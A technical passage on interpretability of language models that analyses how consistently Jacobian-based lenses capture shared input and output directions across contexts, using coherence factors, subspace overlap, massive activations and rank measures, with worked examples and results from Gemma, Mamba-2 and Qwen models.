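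Suppose m is 16 and each Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1. Let the two leading output directions coincide, and let the remaining fifteen directions of one Jacobian be perpendicular to the remaining fifteen of the other. The weighted score is 100/115, or 0.87, while the mean squared cosine is 1/16, or 0.06. If all sixteen singular values were equal, the weighted score would also be 0.06.

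This example also shows the limits of the random orthogonal matrices that Skifstad and colleagues used as a baseline. The singular values of an orthogonal matrix are all equal, so the baseline lacks the peaked spectrum of real Jacobians. It is still strict enough to test for pure chance, because random 16-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.07 at Gemma's width of 2,304, and random directions with a sharply peaked spectrum would usually score less. But the baseline cannot show how many shared directions a score of 0.8 requires, which is most of the 16 when the spectrum is flat but can be only one when it is peaked.

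A useful further comparison would keep each Jacobian's singular values and leading output direction but randomise its other output directions. If the resulting matrices scored nearly as high as the real ones, the leading direction would account for most of the result. A second comparison would remove the leading direction from both matrices and recompute the score.

The residual connection is less of a problem here than for the cosine, because the identity stretches every direction equally and so favours no particular leading subspace. If the learned parts of two Jacobians are unrelated, adding the identity to both leaves their leading subspaces unrelated, provided m is small. At larger m, the identity raises the weighted score. Skifstad and colleagues recommend keeping m far below d because the score becomes insensitive to real differences as m grows, and the identity's effect is another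 reason to do so.

The score's omission of input directions matters more for practical use. Suppose two Jacobians each have a single non-zero singular value of equal size, with the same output direction but perpendicular input directions. Their weighted score is 1. Yet using one to predict the other's response to a random small change gives an average squared error of twice the average squared response, which is double the error from predicting no response. A high score therefore cannot by itself justify steering with fixed Jacobians, because the input directions must also match.

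### Very large coordinates

A few output coordinates with unusually large derivatives could produce this kind of agreement. Row k of a Jacobian contains the derivatives of output coordinate k with respect to all the inputs. If that row has a much larger norm than the others, the leading output direction points almost exactly along coordinate k. Two contexts where row k dominates in this way would have a weighted score close to 1, even if their rows at k were unrelated and their leading input directions therefore had nothing in common.

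*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every transformer examined so far, a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical magnitude and change little from input to input. Such coordinates have distorted comparisons between representations before. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that some activations in GPT-2's next-to-last layer reach 3,000, and that a few dimensions dominate several standard similarity measures.

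However, those measures compare activations, and a large activation can have a small derivative. If a coordinate equals 3,000 on every input, its row in the Jacobian is zero. Massive activations also tend to occur at a single token position, whereas the Gemma Jacobians were all computed at the last token. Outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at most positions, would be a likelier cause if the network's later weights also write strongly to them.

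*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines the leading output directions of the last MLP's second weight matrix, marks entries more than three standard deviations from the mean, and compares their positions with those of the outlier coordinates. The same procedure would work on the leading output directions of a Jacobian. If the marked entries fell on the same few coordinates in every context, one could delete the corresponding rows and recompute the overlap to see how much agreement remains.

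Mamba-2 has a coordinate of this type. Wang and Reid found that coordinate 2107 is 128 times as large as the median coordinate in the middle of the network, and that its row accounts for 12–34% of the norm of their fitted lens. It gives the lens directions for many tokens a common component, which makes them nearly parallel. When Wang and Reid removed the coordinate from the residual stream throughout the middle half of the network, the model gave none of the 37 answers it had previously got right, so the coordinate is not just an artefact. Agreement that comes from such a coordinate is real, but it concerns only one of the 2,560 output dimensions.

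### Shared outputs and different inputs in Mamba-2

For their 200 exact Jacobians from Mamba-2, Wang and Reid measured the input and output sides separately. Instead of comparing pairs, they took one 16-dimensional subspace for all contexts and asked how much of each Jacobian's squared norm it captures. With P as the projector onto that subspace, the share is

‖P J_c‖² / ‖J_c‖² for outputs, and ‖J_c P‖² / ‖J_c‖² for inputs.

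Wang and Reid call this derivative energy. For an output subspace, it is the average share of the squared response that falls inside the subspace when the input changes slightly in a random direction. For an input subspace, it is the share of the average squared response that remains after projecting the change onto the subspace.

At layer 0, the common output subspace captured 66.3% of the energy and the common input subspace captured 7.4%. Random subspaces captured about 0.6%, close to the chance level m/d. The gap between outputs and inputs was widest in early layers.

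The asymmetry explains how the mean cosine at layer 0 could be as low as 0.033 when the strongest output directions overlap so much. If all responses stayed inside the common output subspace, every Jacobian would have the form

J_c = U R_c,

where U is the same in every context and has 16 columns, and R_c is a matrix with 16 rows that depends on the context. The inner product of two Jacobians would then equal the inner product of R_c and R_c′, because U drops out. Those rows determine which changes at layer 0 produce a response. If they are unrelated between contexts, the cosine is 0 even though all the responses lie in the same 16 dimensions. In Mamba-2, then, small changes at the first layer mostly end up in a small set of final directions, but which changes have the largest effect depends heavily on the prompt.

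Coordinate 2107 probably doesn't explain the whole output figure of 66.3%. Even if its row held 34% of each Jacobian's squared norm, the highest share in the fitted lens, about half of the 66.3% would have to come from the other 15 dimensions. This check is rough because the lens and the exact Jacobians are different matrices.

Even the low input figure may overstate how much input structure the Jacobians share. If the common subspace was fitted to the same 200 Jacobians, some of the energy it captures comes from the fitting. In the extreme case, each Jacobian has a single input direction and all 200 directions are perpendicular. A 16-dimensional subspace could then contain 16 of them and capture 16/200 of the energy, or 8%, without any input direction being shared. The measured 7.4% is therefore compatible with no shared input structure, even though it is 12 times the random baseline. The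 same effect is far too small to produce 66.3%.

A second experiment by Wang and Reid avoids this problem on the output side. They built 16-dimensional output subspaces from fitted lenses for three Mamba models, then tested them on exact Jacobians from prompts not used in the fitting. The subspaces captured 12–73% of the Jacobians' energy, depending on the model, depth and distance between source and target, compared with 0.6–0.8% for random subspaces.

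The unweighted overlap between contexts is lower. Wang and Reid compared the leading 16 output directions of Jacobians from the residual stream with those of Jacobians from the recurrent state. The overlap was 0.34–0.80 within the same context and 0.10–0.31 across contexts, where it was still well above chance. A common subspace can hold most of the energy despite this low pairwise overlap, because the energy depends mainly on the few strongest directions, while the overlap weights all 16 equally.

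A measure based on energy can be high because of shared directions that contribute little to a lens's readout. Wang and Reid tested their lenses on prompts with known intermediate concepts, and scored from 0 to 1 how highly the readout ranked each concept. On multi-step questions, the combined lens for Mamba-2's residual stream and state scored 0.679. Keeping only the 16 shared output directions reduced the score to 0.233, while removing them reduced it only to 0.643. Across three models and six tasks, keeping only the shared directions typically reduced the score by about two-thirds.

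The input side also determines the direction the lens uses for each token. Ostrow and colleagues show that for a token with unembedding vector w, this direction is J̄ᵀw, a weighted sum of input singular directions. In a single context, the corresponding direction J_cᵀw is the one in which a small push most increases the final activation's component along w. If the input directions vary greatly across contexts, the best push for the same token can too.

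*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports variation of this kind in a more direct test. For each concept, it samples eight neutral contexts and finds the direction that best promotes the concept in each. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept are nearly perpendicular across contexts. They become more similar in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine stays below 0.2, and a direction moved from one context to another keeps only 10–40% of its alignment. These low values don't rule out a shared component. Unrelated directions at a width of 2,560 typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.1 would be five times that.

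## Which directions are carried the same way in every context

Relative variance and pairwise cosine summarise a whole matrix in one number, so they cannot show whether a few input directions have the same effect in every context. For example, Wang and Reid found a mean cosine of 0.033 for the first layer of Mamba-2. Every direction might be very slightly consistent, with a cosine of 0.033 between its responses in two contexts. But if all responses were equally long, the result could also mean that about 84 of 2,560 perpendicular directions had identical responses in every context and the rest had unrelated ones. The mean Jacobian would then be exact for those 84 directions, which might be enough for a lens.

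Telling these cases apart requires a measure for one direction at a time. For an input direction v of length 1, the ratio

‖J̄v‖² / E‖J_c v‖²

is the counterpart of 1 − V. Its average over a full set of perpendicular directions, with each direction weighted by its mean squared response, equals 1 − V for the whole matrix.

### Response size and two kinds of coherence

Ostrow and colleagues work with the length of J̄v itself and split it into three factors. They separate target positions by lag, the number of tokens τ from source to target. Write J_{c,τ} for the Jacobian at one lag, J_c for its average over lags 1 to H, and J̄ for the average of J_c over contexts. The factors are

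a(v) = E_{c,τ} ‖J_{c,τ} v‖

ρ_τ(v) = E_c ‖J_c v‖ / E_{c,τ} ‖J_{c,τ} v‖

ρ_c(v) = ‖J̄v‖ / E_c ‖J_c v‖

Here a is the average size of the response. The lag coherence ρ_τ measures how well the responses at different later tokens agree in direction, and the context coherence ρ_c measures the same agreement across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1, because the average of several vectors is never longer than their average length. Multiplying the three factors cancels everything except the last numerator:

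a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v) = ‖J̄v‖

The leading input direction of J̄ is the unit vector with the longest averaged response, and therefore the highest product. Each later singular direction has the highest product among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. A direction can therefore rank highly through strength or consistency, but it is absent from the lens if any factor is zero.

Context coherence does not measure differences in response strength. If half the contexts respond with x and half with 3x, ρ_c is 1, although a whole matrix that varied this way would have a relative variance of 0.2. Coherence also tends to be higher than the average cosine between responses. When all responses have the same length, ρ_c² is the average cosine between the responses of two contexts, so a coherence of 0.5 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.25.

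Lag coherence can be 1 even when an effect is brief. If a push changes the activation at the next token and at no later one, there is only one response and no other to compare it with, so ρ_τ is 1. The short duration lowers a instead, because a averages over all lags.

The split between lag coherence and context coherence also depends on which average is taken first. Suppose that in one context a push produces a response x at one token and a response y at the next, where y is perpendicular to x and has the same length. In another context, the order is y, then x. Averaging over lags first gives (x + y)/2 in both contexts, so lag coherence is 0.71 and context coherence is 1. Averaging over contexts first gives (x + y)/2 at both lags, so lag coherence is 1 and context coherence is 0.71. The product is the same in either order.

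The lags start at 1, so the identity cannot inflate either coherence, but excluding same-position pairs also makes the lens somewhat different from the usual one. Yan and colleagues found that a lens for Qwen3-8B gave worse readouts without these pairs. On average, an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens at 15.0 combinations of layer and position per prompt, down from 18.7.

### A strong direction that vanishes from the average

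Suppose two equally common contexts have the Jacobians diag(1, 3) and diag(1, −3) at every lag. In each context, a push along the second coordinate has three times the effect of a push along the first, so the second coordinate is the leading singular direction. But its effects in the two contexts have opposite signs, so they cancel in the mean Jacobian, which is diag(1, 0).

| Input direction | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Length of averaged response |
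|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second coordinate | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The relative variance is 0.9, yet the mean predicts the response to the first coordinate perfectly. The responses to the second coordinate cancel completely only when the sign flips in exactly half of the contexts. If the sign flips in a share p of contexts, the second coordinate has a context coherence of |1 − 2p| and an averaged response of length 3|1 − 2p|. When p is 10%, that length is 2.4, which is still larger than the first coordinate's. It is smaller than the first coordinate's only when p is between one third and two thirds.

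Murphy and Brostow point out that, with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed, the lens direction for a token gives the steepest expected increase in the token's score for a small push, even when the Jacobians vary between prompts. In the same example, suppose a token's score is the sum of the two output coordinates. The lens direction is then (1, 0), and a unit push along it raises the score by 1 in both contexts. The best direction in the context diag(1, 3) is (1, 3)/√10, which raises the score there by 3.16 but lowers it by 2.53 in the other context. The lens direction gives the largest average increase over the two contexts, but less than a third of the increase available in either one.

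Averaging squared responses avoids the cancellation. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) does this for an image encoder to measure how different two pictures look to a person. It uses the matrix E[JᵀJ], and the mean squared response to a direction v is vᵀE[JᵀJ]v. In the example above the matrix is diag(1, 9), so the second coordinate has the larger mean squared response. E[JᵀJ] identifies directions that have a strong effect in many contexts, even if the effect differs between them, whereas J̄ identifies directions whose effect is also consistent. Fitting both matrices would make it possible to search for the directions with the highest ratio of ‖J̄v‖² to E‖J_c v‖², which are the most consistent regardless of strength.

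### A test on unfamiliar text

Ostrow and colleagues tested whether lens directions keep their coherence on text unlike the text used for fitting. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, with the source at the middle block and the target at the last. For each model, they fitted a lens to the first 192 tokens of 512 WikiText articles, skipping the first 16 tokens of each, and took the lens's 50 leading input directions. They then computed the response to each direction at the next 128 tokens in 80 new contexts, 16 each from news articles, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. They ran the test five times each on Gemma and Llama and three times on each Qwen model, with fresh samples for each run.

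For comparison, they took 50 directions from each of four other methods:

- principal components, along which the activations vary most
- slow features, along which the activations change least from one token to the next
- dynamical components, whose past values carry the most information about their future ones
- random directions

All three factors declined steadily down the ranking of the lens directions in all four models. The other methods gave much less orderly results. The lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones.

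The product formula guarantees only that the product of strength and coherence falls with rank on the text used to fit the lens. Each factor need not fall, since the directions could be ranked by strength alone while their coherence followed no pattern. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a ranking from encyclopaedia articles will hold for recipes and contracts.

V is the relative squared error for a change in a random direction, so the squared context coherence of random directions is about 1 − V for the lag-averaged Jacobians, or somewhat higher if response lengths vary. If lens directions are more coherent than random ones, the Jacobian's consistency is concentrated in some directions, as in the 84-direction case, rather than spread evenly.

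Small samples inflate low coherences, as they do estimates of 1 − V. Unrelated responses of equal length would give a context coherence of about 0.11 with 80 contexts, and a lag coherence of about 0.09 with 128 lags.

Principal components had surprisingly large responses. On Qwen3-14B, they matched the lens directions in response size from about the sixth direction onwards, so size alone does not explain the lens's ranking there. The lens's 50 directions have the largest possible total squared averaged response under the fitted matrix for any set of 50 perpendicular directions. Where response sizes match, any advantage of the lens directions must come from coherence.

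All three factors also fell more steeply with rank in Qwen3-14B than in the smaller models. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that coherent directions are confined to a smaller subspace in larger models, but four models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences.

They acknowledge that they used one fitting dataset, one source layer and one lag window. The choice of window can change the ranking. For example, one response might have length 1 and last for one token, while another has length 0.1 and stays constant for 128 tokens. Averaged over 128 lags, their lengths are 0.008 and 0.1, so the lasting effect ranks higher. Averaged over five lags, they are 0.2 and 0.1, so the brief effect ranks higher. Another limitation is that the test covers singular directions, while lens readouts use token directions, which are mixtures of singular directions.

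### Agreement under larger pushes

Experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, give a rough idea of coherence for pushes of practical size. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors derived from seven types of prompt and reports that between 29% and 43% of evaluation samples moved away from the intended behaviour, depending on the prompt type. On individual datasets, the share of these sign flips ranged from 3% to 50%. If all the effects were equally large, flips in 29% and 43% of samples would give coherences of 0.42 and 0.14. However, these figures describe only the model's preference between answers, and a vector's effect on that preference can reverse while its effect on the rest of the activation stays the same.

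Shifts in whole activations do show some agreement across tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a steering vector for one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a time. It then measured how each vector shifted the activations in later layers, and averaged the cosine between the shift at each token and the mean shift. If all shifts are equally long, this average is the context coherence, except that the push from the steering vector is not small. The average cosine was at least 0.8 one layer after the push and then declined, but it stayed above 0.3 and rose again in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the lowest values were in the middle layers.

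An average of 0.3 still implies a cosine of only about 0.09 between the shifts at two typical tokens. The residual connection partly explains the high value after one layer. These vectors are also a favourable sample, because training favoured vectors that are useful across many problems of one kind.

### Hidden states with known coherence

Nobody knows in advance how coherent a direction should be in a real language model, so Ostrow and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate it. The task has a hidden process with three independent states, each a position on a small ring. At every step, each state moves a fixed number of places with a probability called its persistence, and otherwise jumps to a random place. In some versions, each state also drifts randomly by one place. Each token reveals the three states with a probability of about 0.2, and the task is to predict the next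 token.

The optimal predictor is a Bayes filter, which keeps a running estimate of each state and replaces it with the true state whenever a token reveals it. Its Jacobian has an exact formula, so Ostrow and colleagues could vary one factor at a time. They also trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on the same sequences, with eight random seeds per version of the task.

| Property that differs between the three states | Values | Factor that changes | Its values in the filter |
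|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Response size, summed over lags | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Places moved per step, on a ring of 8 | 0, 2, 4 | Lag coherence | 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| Mean of the key | 1, 0.75, 0 | Context coherence | 1, 0.75, 0 |

The lag coherence is 0.24 for a state that jumps to the opposite side of the ring at every step, so the effect of a push on the estimate changes sign with each token. The effect also shrinks, on average, to r = 0.61 of its previous size with each token, partly because a new token may reveal the state and make the old evidence irrelevant. The effects therefore add up to r − r² + r³ − … = r/(1 + r), or 0.38. If the sign didn't change, they would add up to r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r), or 1.59. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.24.

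An average with alternating weights would recover this state. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this to a family of lenses that each multiply the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. The usual lens has ω = 0. In the toy task, changing ω raised the weight of the state that moved round its ring at the matching speed.

The key controls context coherence. In this version each state has two possible values and a key of +1 or −1, and a key of −1 at one token flips the value that the next token displays. The same displayed value therefore means opposite things under the two keys, and its effect on the filter's later estimates is S when the key is +1 and −S when the key is −1. A key with mean ψ is +1 with probability (1 + ψ)/2, so the average effect is ψ times the average of S, while the effect's average length stays the same. The context coherence is therefore exactly ψ. For example, at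 ψ = 0.75, 87.5% of contexts have one sign and 12.5% have the other, a difference of 0.75.

Context coherence in the trained transformers' lenses followed the predicted order across the three states, but its values covered a narrower range than the filter's. It was much higher than the filter's value of 0 for the state with ψ = 0, and lower than the filter's values for the more coherent states. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting context-independent information.

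Another explanation is possible for the residual stream between the two blocks, where attention in the first block could already have used the key to undo the flip. A direction that represents the corrected value should then have the same effect under either key. This cannot explain the similar compression at the token embeddings, which come before any attention. Results were also noisier in this version of the task, and several lens directions matched the key, or whether a token revealed the states, rather than the states themselves.

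A further experiment tested the prediction that a stationary state and a moving one swap places in the ranking where the products of their factors are equal. The filter's formula gives the same lens weight to a state that makes a quarter-turn per token with persistence 0.95 and a stationary state with persistence of about 0.65. The crossing points measured on the filter matched the predictions. In 220 trained transformers, they differed from the predictions by up to about 0.07 in persistence, in opposite directions at the two layers.

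### Coherence and activation variance

Activations can vary little along a coherent direction. The three factors describe the effect of a push along the direction, whereas activation variance depends on how often and how far the model's own activations move along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that coherence and activation variance can be completely unrelated. In their example, one direction has the same effect in every context and at every lag, while the effect of another changes sign with context and lag. The lens contains only the first direction. If the activations have variance 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the lens holds 1% of the total variance. Swapping the two variances raises that share to 99% without changing any Jacobian.

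They use this to interpret a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that the J-space, the set of activations built from a few token directions of the lens, never accounts for more than 10% of activation variance. The proof shows that such a low share is compatible with strong, coherent effects, but doesn't predict it, since a 90% share would be equally compatible.

Shares of variance can also depend heavily on a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one principal component holds 92–93% of the variance in layers 3 to 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. All the directions perpendicular to it share less than 8%, regardless of how they affect the output. In untrained copies of the model, the top component holds at most about 5%.

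The large responses to principal components indicate that the two properties are not independent in trained networks. The relationship can also be reversed. In the image encoder, Saini and colleagues kept the 64 of 384 directions to which the output was most sensitive. Across 120 distortions of one photograph, that subspace accounted for 9.6% of the squared change in the early activations, compared with 16.7% expected by chance, so these distortions moved the activations mostly along directions with little effect on the output.

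Mackey and colleagues tested whether coherence is related to the directions in which activations vary. For each context, they estimated the local directions of variation by tracing how changes between similar input tokens would move the activation. They then restricted the Jacobian to those directions, averaged the restricted matrices across contexts, and compared how much they cancelled with how much the full Jacobians did. The restricted matrices cancelled increasingly in later layers, especially in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, and OLMo-2 7B showed a weaker version of the same trend.

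The local directions change between contexts, so this does not show that a fixed direction has a less consistent effect when activations vary along it. Suppose the Jacobian is the identity everywhere, but activations vary along the first coordinate in one context and along the second in another. The restricted Jacobians are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), and their mean has half the squared norm of either, even though a push in any direction has the same effect in both contexts. Measuring context coherence at each layer along a fixed set of high-variance directions would separate changes in the Jacobian from changes in the directions along which activations vary.

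## The rank of the shared and the context-specific parts

If only some input directions have a consistent effect, the part of the Jacobian that all contexts share could occupy few dimensions even when each context's own matrix occupies many. The reverse can also happen. To find out which, write each Jacobian as a sum,

J_c = S + R_c

where S is the shared component and R_c the context-specific component.

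### Choosing the shared part

The Jacobians do not determine S, because adding a constant matrix to S and subtracting it from every R_c leaves every J_c unchanged. S therefore has no definite rank until a study defines S.

The simplest choice for the shared part is the mean Jacobian, S = J̄. The context-specific parts R_c then average to zero, and V is their share of the Jacobians' average squared norm.

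The shared part can also be defined as a common subspace. If P projects onto k fixed output directions, then J_c = PJ_c + (I − P)J_c. The term PJ_c has rank at most k but still varies with context, so the contexts share a subspace rather than a matrix. Saini and colleagues use a common subspace on the input side of their image encoder, spanned by the leading k eigenvectors of E[JᵀJ]. No other k-dimensional subspace captures a larger squared response on average over images. A subspace fitted to one image captures more for that image. If M_x is the average of JᵀJ for that image and M is the average over all images, the common subspace's shortfall is at most twice the sum of the k largest singular values of M_x − M. The median shortfall in their encoder was 5.0%.

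A study can also define S as a set of modes, meaning fixed pairs of input and output directions with fixed strengths, and put everything else into R_c. The R_c then need not average to zero, so the mean Jacobian is S plus the mean of the R_c.

### Counting dimensions

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It says little about a measured Jacobian, because rounding and sampling noise make nearly all of them non-zero. Three other counts are more useful, with σ₁ as the largest singular value of a matrix A:

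- The numerical rank is the number of singular values above a small fraction of σ₁.
- The stable rank is ‖A‖²/σ₁². It is 1 if a single direction produces the whole response, and d for the identity matrix of width d.
- The 90% count is the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to 90% of ‖A‖².

The numerical rank, stable rank and 90% count of the same matrix can differ widely. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a squared Frobenius norm of 199. Its numerical rank is 100 for any tolerance below a tenth of the largest singular value, its stable rank is 1.99, and its 90% count is 81. The stable rank is low because one direction holds about half of the squared norm, and the 90% count is high because the rest is spread evenly over the other 99 directions.

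Numerical rank also depends on the tolerance. *Flat oceans* (2026), which studies the Jacobians of small networks in 64-bit precision, counts singular values above 10⁻⁹σ₁ and repeats the count at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². For networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, most ranks are the same at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². In 32-bit precision, the relative rounding error is about 10⁻⁷, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would count singular values that are only rounding noise. A common rule multiplies the rounding error by the larger dimension of the matrix, which gives a tolerance of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at width 4,096. Wang and Reid use a similar rule and find that their lens for Mamba-2's recurrent state has a numerical rank below 16 at 28 of 63 blocks. The state has many more coordinates than the residual stream, so the rule gives a looser tolerance, and the singular values after the sixteenth may be small without being zero.

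The residual connection adds an identity matrix to a same-position Jacobian. This matrix has full rank, so the rank of S describes what the blocks have learned only after subtracting αI, the multiple of the identity closest to J̄.

### Three separate ranks

The rank of S, the rank of each R_c, and the number of dimensions that the set of all R_c spans are three different quantities. To find the third, we treat each R_c as a point with d² coordinates and count the independent directions in which the set of points extends. In the table, ξ_c is a number that varies between contexts, and u and v are unit vectors.

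| Context-specific part | Rank of each R_c | Dimensions the set spans |
|---|---|---|
| ξ_c I | d | 1 |
| ξ_c u vᵀ | 1 | 1 |
| u_c v_cᵀ, with unrelated directions in each context | 1 | up to d² |

If the R_c together span only a few dimensions, a few stored matrices and a few coefficients per context can reproduce every J_c, giving a better approximation than the mean. Low rank in each R_c is not enough for this. For example, if all of Mamba-2's responses lay in the same 16 output directions, no R_c could have a rank above 16, but the R_c together could still span 16 × 2,560 = 40,960 dimensions.

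### Estimating each rank from a sample

Measuring the rank of a single R_c requires the full matrix. A few random projections are enough to estimate a squared norm, but 32 of them produce an estimate with at most 32 non-zero singular values, whatever the true rank is.

The dimensions of a set of N Jacobians can be measured by subtracting the sample mean from each one, computing the inner product of every pair of deviations, and finding the eigenvalues λ of the resulting N × N matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how far the set extends in one direction. At most N − 1 of them can be non-zero, because the deviations add up to zero, so the last is minus the sum of the others. With two contexts, for instance, the deviations are (J₁ − J₂)/2 and (J₂ − J₁)/2, which lie on one line.

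This limit is severe for Jacobians. A sample of 768 contexts can reveal at most 767 dimensions of variation, whereas a matrix of width 2,304 has 5.3 million entries. A useful check is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², an effective number of dimensions. If all deviations have the same norm, it equals

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²)

where ρ² is the mean squared cosine between the deviations of two different contexts. With ρ = 0.1, it is 50 for 100 contexts and 89 for 768, and it approaches 100 as the sample grows. If the deviations are unrelated, it is about N for any feasible sample size. A participation ratio that keeps growing in proportion to N is therefore a sign that the sample is too small to measure the dimension of the variation.

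Sampling noise also inflates the rank of S when S is the mean. At the first layer of Mamba-2, where 1 − V is about 0.033, a mean over 200 contexts would contain noise with a squared norm equal to 15% of ‖J̄‖². Even if J̄ had rank 1, its one direction would account for only about 87% of the sample mean's squared norm, so reaching 90% would require counting directions that are pure noise.

Splitting the sample avoids this. The mean Jacobian over half the contexts gives pairs of singular directions u_i and v_i, and each pair is tested by computing u_iᵀMv_i, where M is the mean over the other half. A strong shared pair keeps most of its singular value, while a pair produced by noise gives a value near zero.

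### How averaging changes the spectrum

Averaging Jacobians can make the spectrum flatter or steeper. Suppose every Jacobian has singular values 4, 2 and 1 on the same three pairs of input and output directions, and the six ways to assign these values to the pairs are equally common. Each pair then has an average singular value of (4 + 2 + 1)/3 = 7/3, so the mean Jacobian stretches all three input directions equally. Its squared Frobenius norm is 3 × (7/3)² = 16.3, compared with 21 for each individual Jacobian, so V is 1 − 16.3/21 = 0.22.

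The earlier matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(2, −1) both have rank 2, but their mean, diag(2, 0), has rank 1 because their second diagonal entries cancel.

| | Reordered values | Flipped sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of each J_c | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Stable rank of the mean | 3 | 1 |
| Rank of each R_c | 3 | 1 |
| Dimensions the R_c span | 2 | 1 |
| V | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The two populations have almost the same V and similar individual spectra, but averaging raises the stable rank of one and lowers that of the other. In the reordered case, the deviations R_c together span a space whose dimension is lower than the rank of any single R_c, because they are all diagonal matrices whose entries add up to zero.

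Ostrow and colleagues generalize the reordering example by randomly assigning the singular values e^(−β), e^(−2β), …, e^(−dβ) to d fixed pairs. As the number of contexts grows, the singular values of the mean all approach the same number. At a realistic width of d = 1,000, with β = 0.1, each Jacobian has a stable rank of 5.5, while the mean has a stable rank of 1,000 and V is 0.98. A flat spectrum in a fitted lens is therefore not evidence that the individual Jacobians have high rank.

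The sign example also shows why numerical rank is a poor measure for a mean. In a random sample of 200 contexts, the two signs rarely balance exactly, so the mean's second singular value would typically be about 0.07. Its numerical rank would be 2, the same as for the individual matrices, but its stable rank would be 1.001.

### The shared-mode model

To explain which directions survive averaging, Ostrow and colleagues define S through modes that grow or shrink exponentially. Their model for the Jacobian at a lag of τ tokens is

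J_{c,τ} = Σ_i e^(Tχ_i + τγ_i) u_i v_i* + Σ_j e^(Tχ_cj + τγ_cj) u_cj v_cj*

The input directions v_i and output directions u_i are the same in every context in the left-hand sum, but specific to context c in the right-hand sum. T is the number of layers between source and target, and χ is a mode's growth rate per layer. The complex number γ = μ + iθ combines a growth rate μ and a rotation θ per token, and the asterisk denotes the conjugate transpose.

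Mode strengths depend exponentially on T, so they become more unequal over longer spans. If two modes differ by 0.2 in χ, their strengths differ by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, after 30 layers. If the rates are fixed, the Jacobians from the earliest layers should therefore have the lowest stable rank.

Averaging over lags 1 to H multiplies each shared mode by

f_H(γ) = (1/H) Σ_τ e^(τγ).

With 128 lags, this factor is 0.56 for a mode that shrinks by 1% per token. It is 0 for a mode that rotates by 90° per token without shrinking, so S can lose rank even before averaging over contexts.

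From here on, S and R_c stand for the two parts after this averaging over lags. Let B be the average of R_c over contexts, so that J̄ = S + B, and let ‖·‖₂ be the largest singular value of a matrix. The model makes two assumptions about the context-specific part:

E‖R_c‖₂² ≤ ‖S‖₂²

E|⟨R_c v, R_c′ v⟩| ≤ η E‖R_c‖₂² for every unit vector v

The upper line limits the size of the context-specific responses. The lower line is the overlap condition. It requires that two independent contexts, c and c′, respond to the same input in nearly perpendicular directions, and the smaller η is, the stricter this becomes. The squared length of Bv is the average of ⟨R_c v, R_c′ v⟩, so together the two assumptions give

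‖B‖₂ ≤ √η ‖S‖₂.

Two standard results turn this into statements about the lens. Weyl's inequality limits how far each singular value can move:

|σ_i(J̄) − σ_i(S)| ≤ ‖B‖₂.

Wedin's theorem limits how far the leading k input directions can turn. If θ is the largest principal angle between the leading input subspaces of J̄ and S, then

sin θ ≤ ‖B‖₂ / (Δ_k − ‖B‖₂), with Δ_k = σ_k(S) − σ_{k+1}(S),

provided that the gap Δ_k is larger than ‖B‖₂.

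Suppose S has rank 2, with singular values 10 and 6, and η is 0.01. Then ‖B‖₂ is at most 1. The two leading singular values of the lens lie within 1 of 10 and 6, all the others are at most 1, and the leading plane turns by no more than 11.5°. If η is 0.09, an overlap of 9%, ‖B‖₂ can be as large as 3 and the bound on sin θ becomes 1, so it no longer limits the angle.

The bounds also show that the number of singular values of the lens J̄ above ‖B‖₂ is a lower bound on the rank of S, because only those singular values must come from shared modes. Smaller ones can come from B, which can add small singular values in every other direction even if S has rank 2.

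### Where the assumptions could fail

Ostrow and colleagues describe their model as illustrative. It treats growth across layers and growth across tokens as independent, and it requires the directions to be exactly the same in every context, which may not hold in real networks. Their measure of context coherence, which is how well responses to one input direction agree across contexts, does not require the directions to match exactly.

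The overlap condition is also stricter than the result requires. In the sign example with S = diag(2, 0), the context-specific parts are diag(0, 1) and diag(0, −1). They cancel exactly, so the lens equals S, but η does not depend on their signs and is 1, which makes the bound useless. Contexts can meet the condition by differing in their input directions, their output directions or both. At the first layer of Mamba-2, where contexts share strong output directions but few input directions, input differences might be enough.

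The size assumption looks less secure. Wang and Reid's figures for that layer allow a rough test with the mean as S. If all Jacobians are assumed to have the same norm, scaled so that its square is 1, the squared norm of S equals the mean cosine, 0.033, so ‖S‖₂² is at most 0.033. A common 16-dimensional output subspace holds 0.663 of the squared norm of the Jacobians. S accounts for at most 0.033 of that, which leaves at least 0.63 for the context-specific parts. Even if this were spread equally over the 16 directions, the average of ‖R_c‖₂² would be 0.63/16 = 0.039, which exceeds the upper bound on ‖S‖₂². Concentration in fewer directions would widen the difference.

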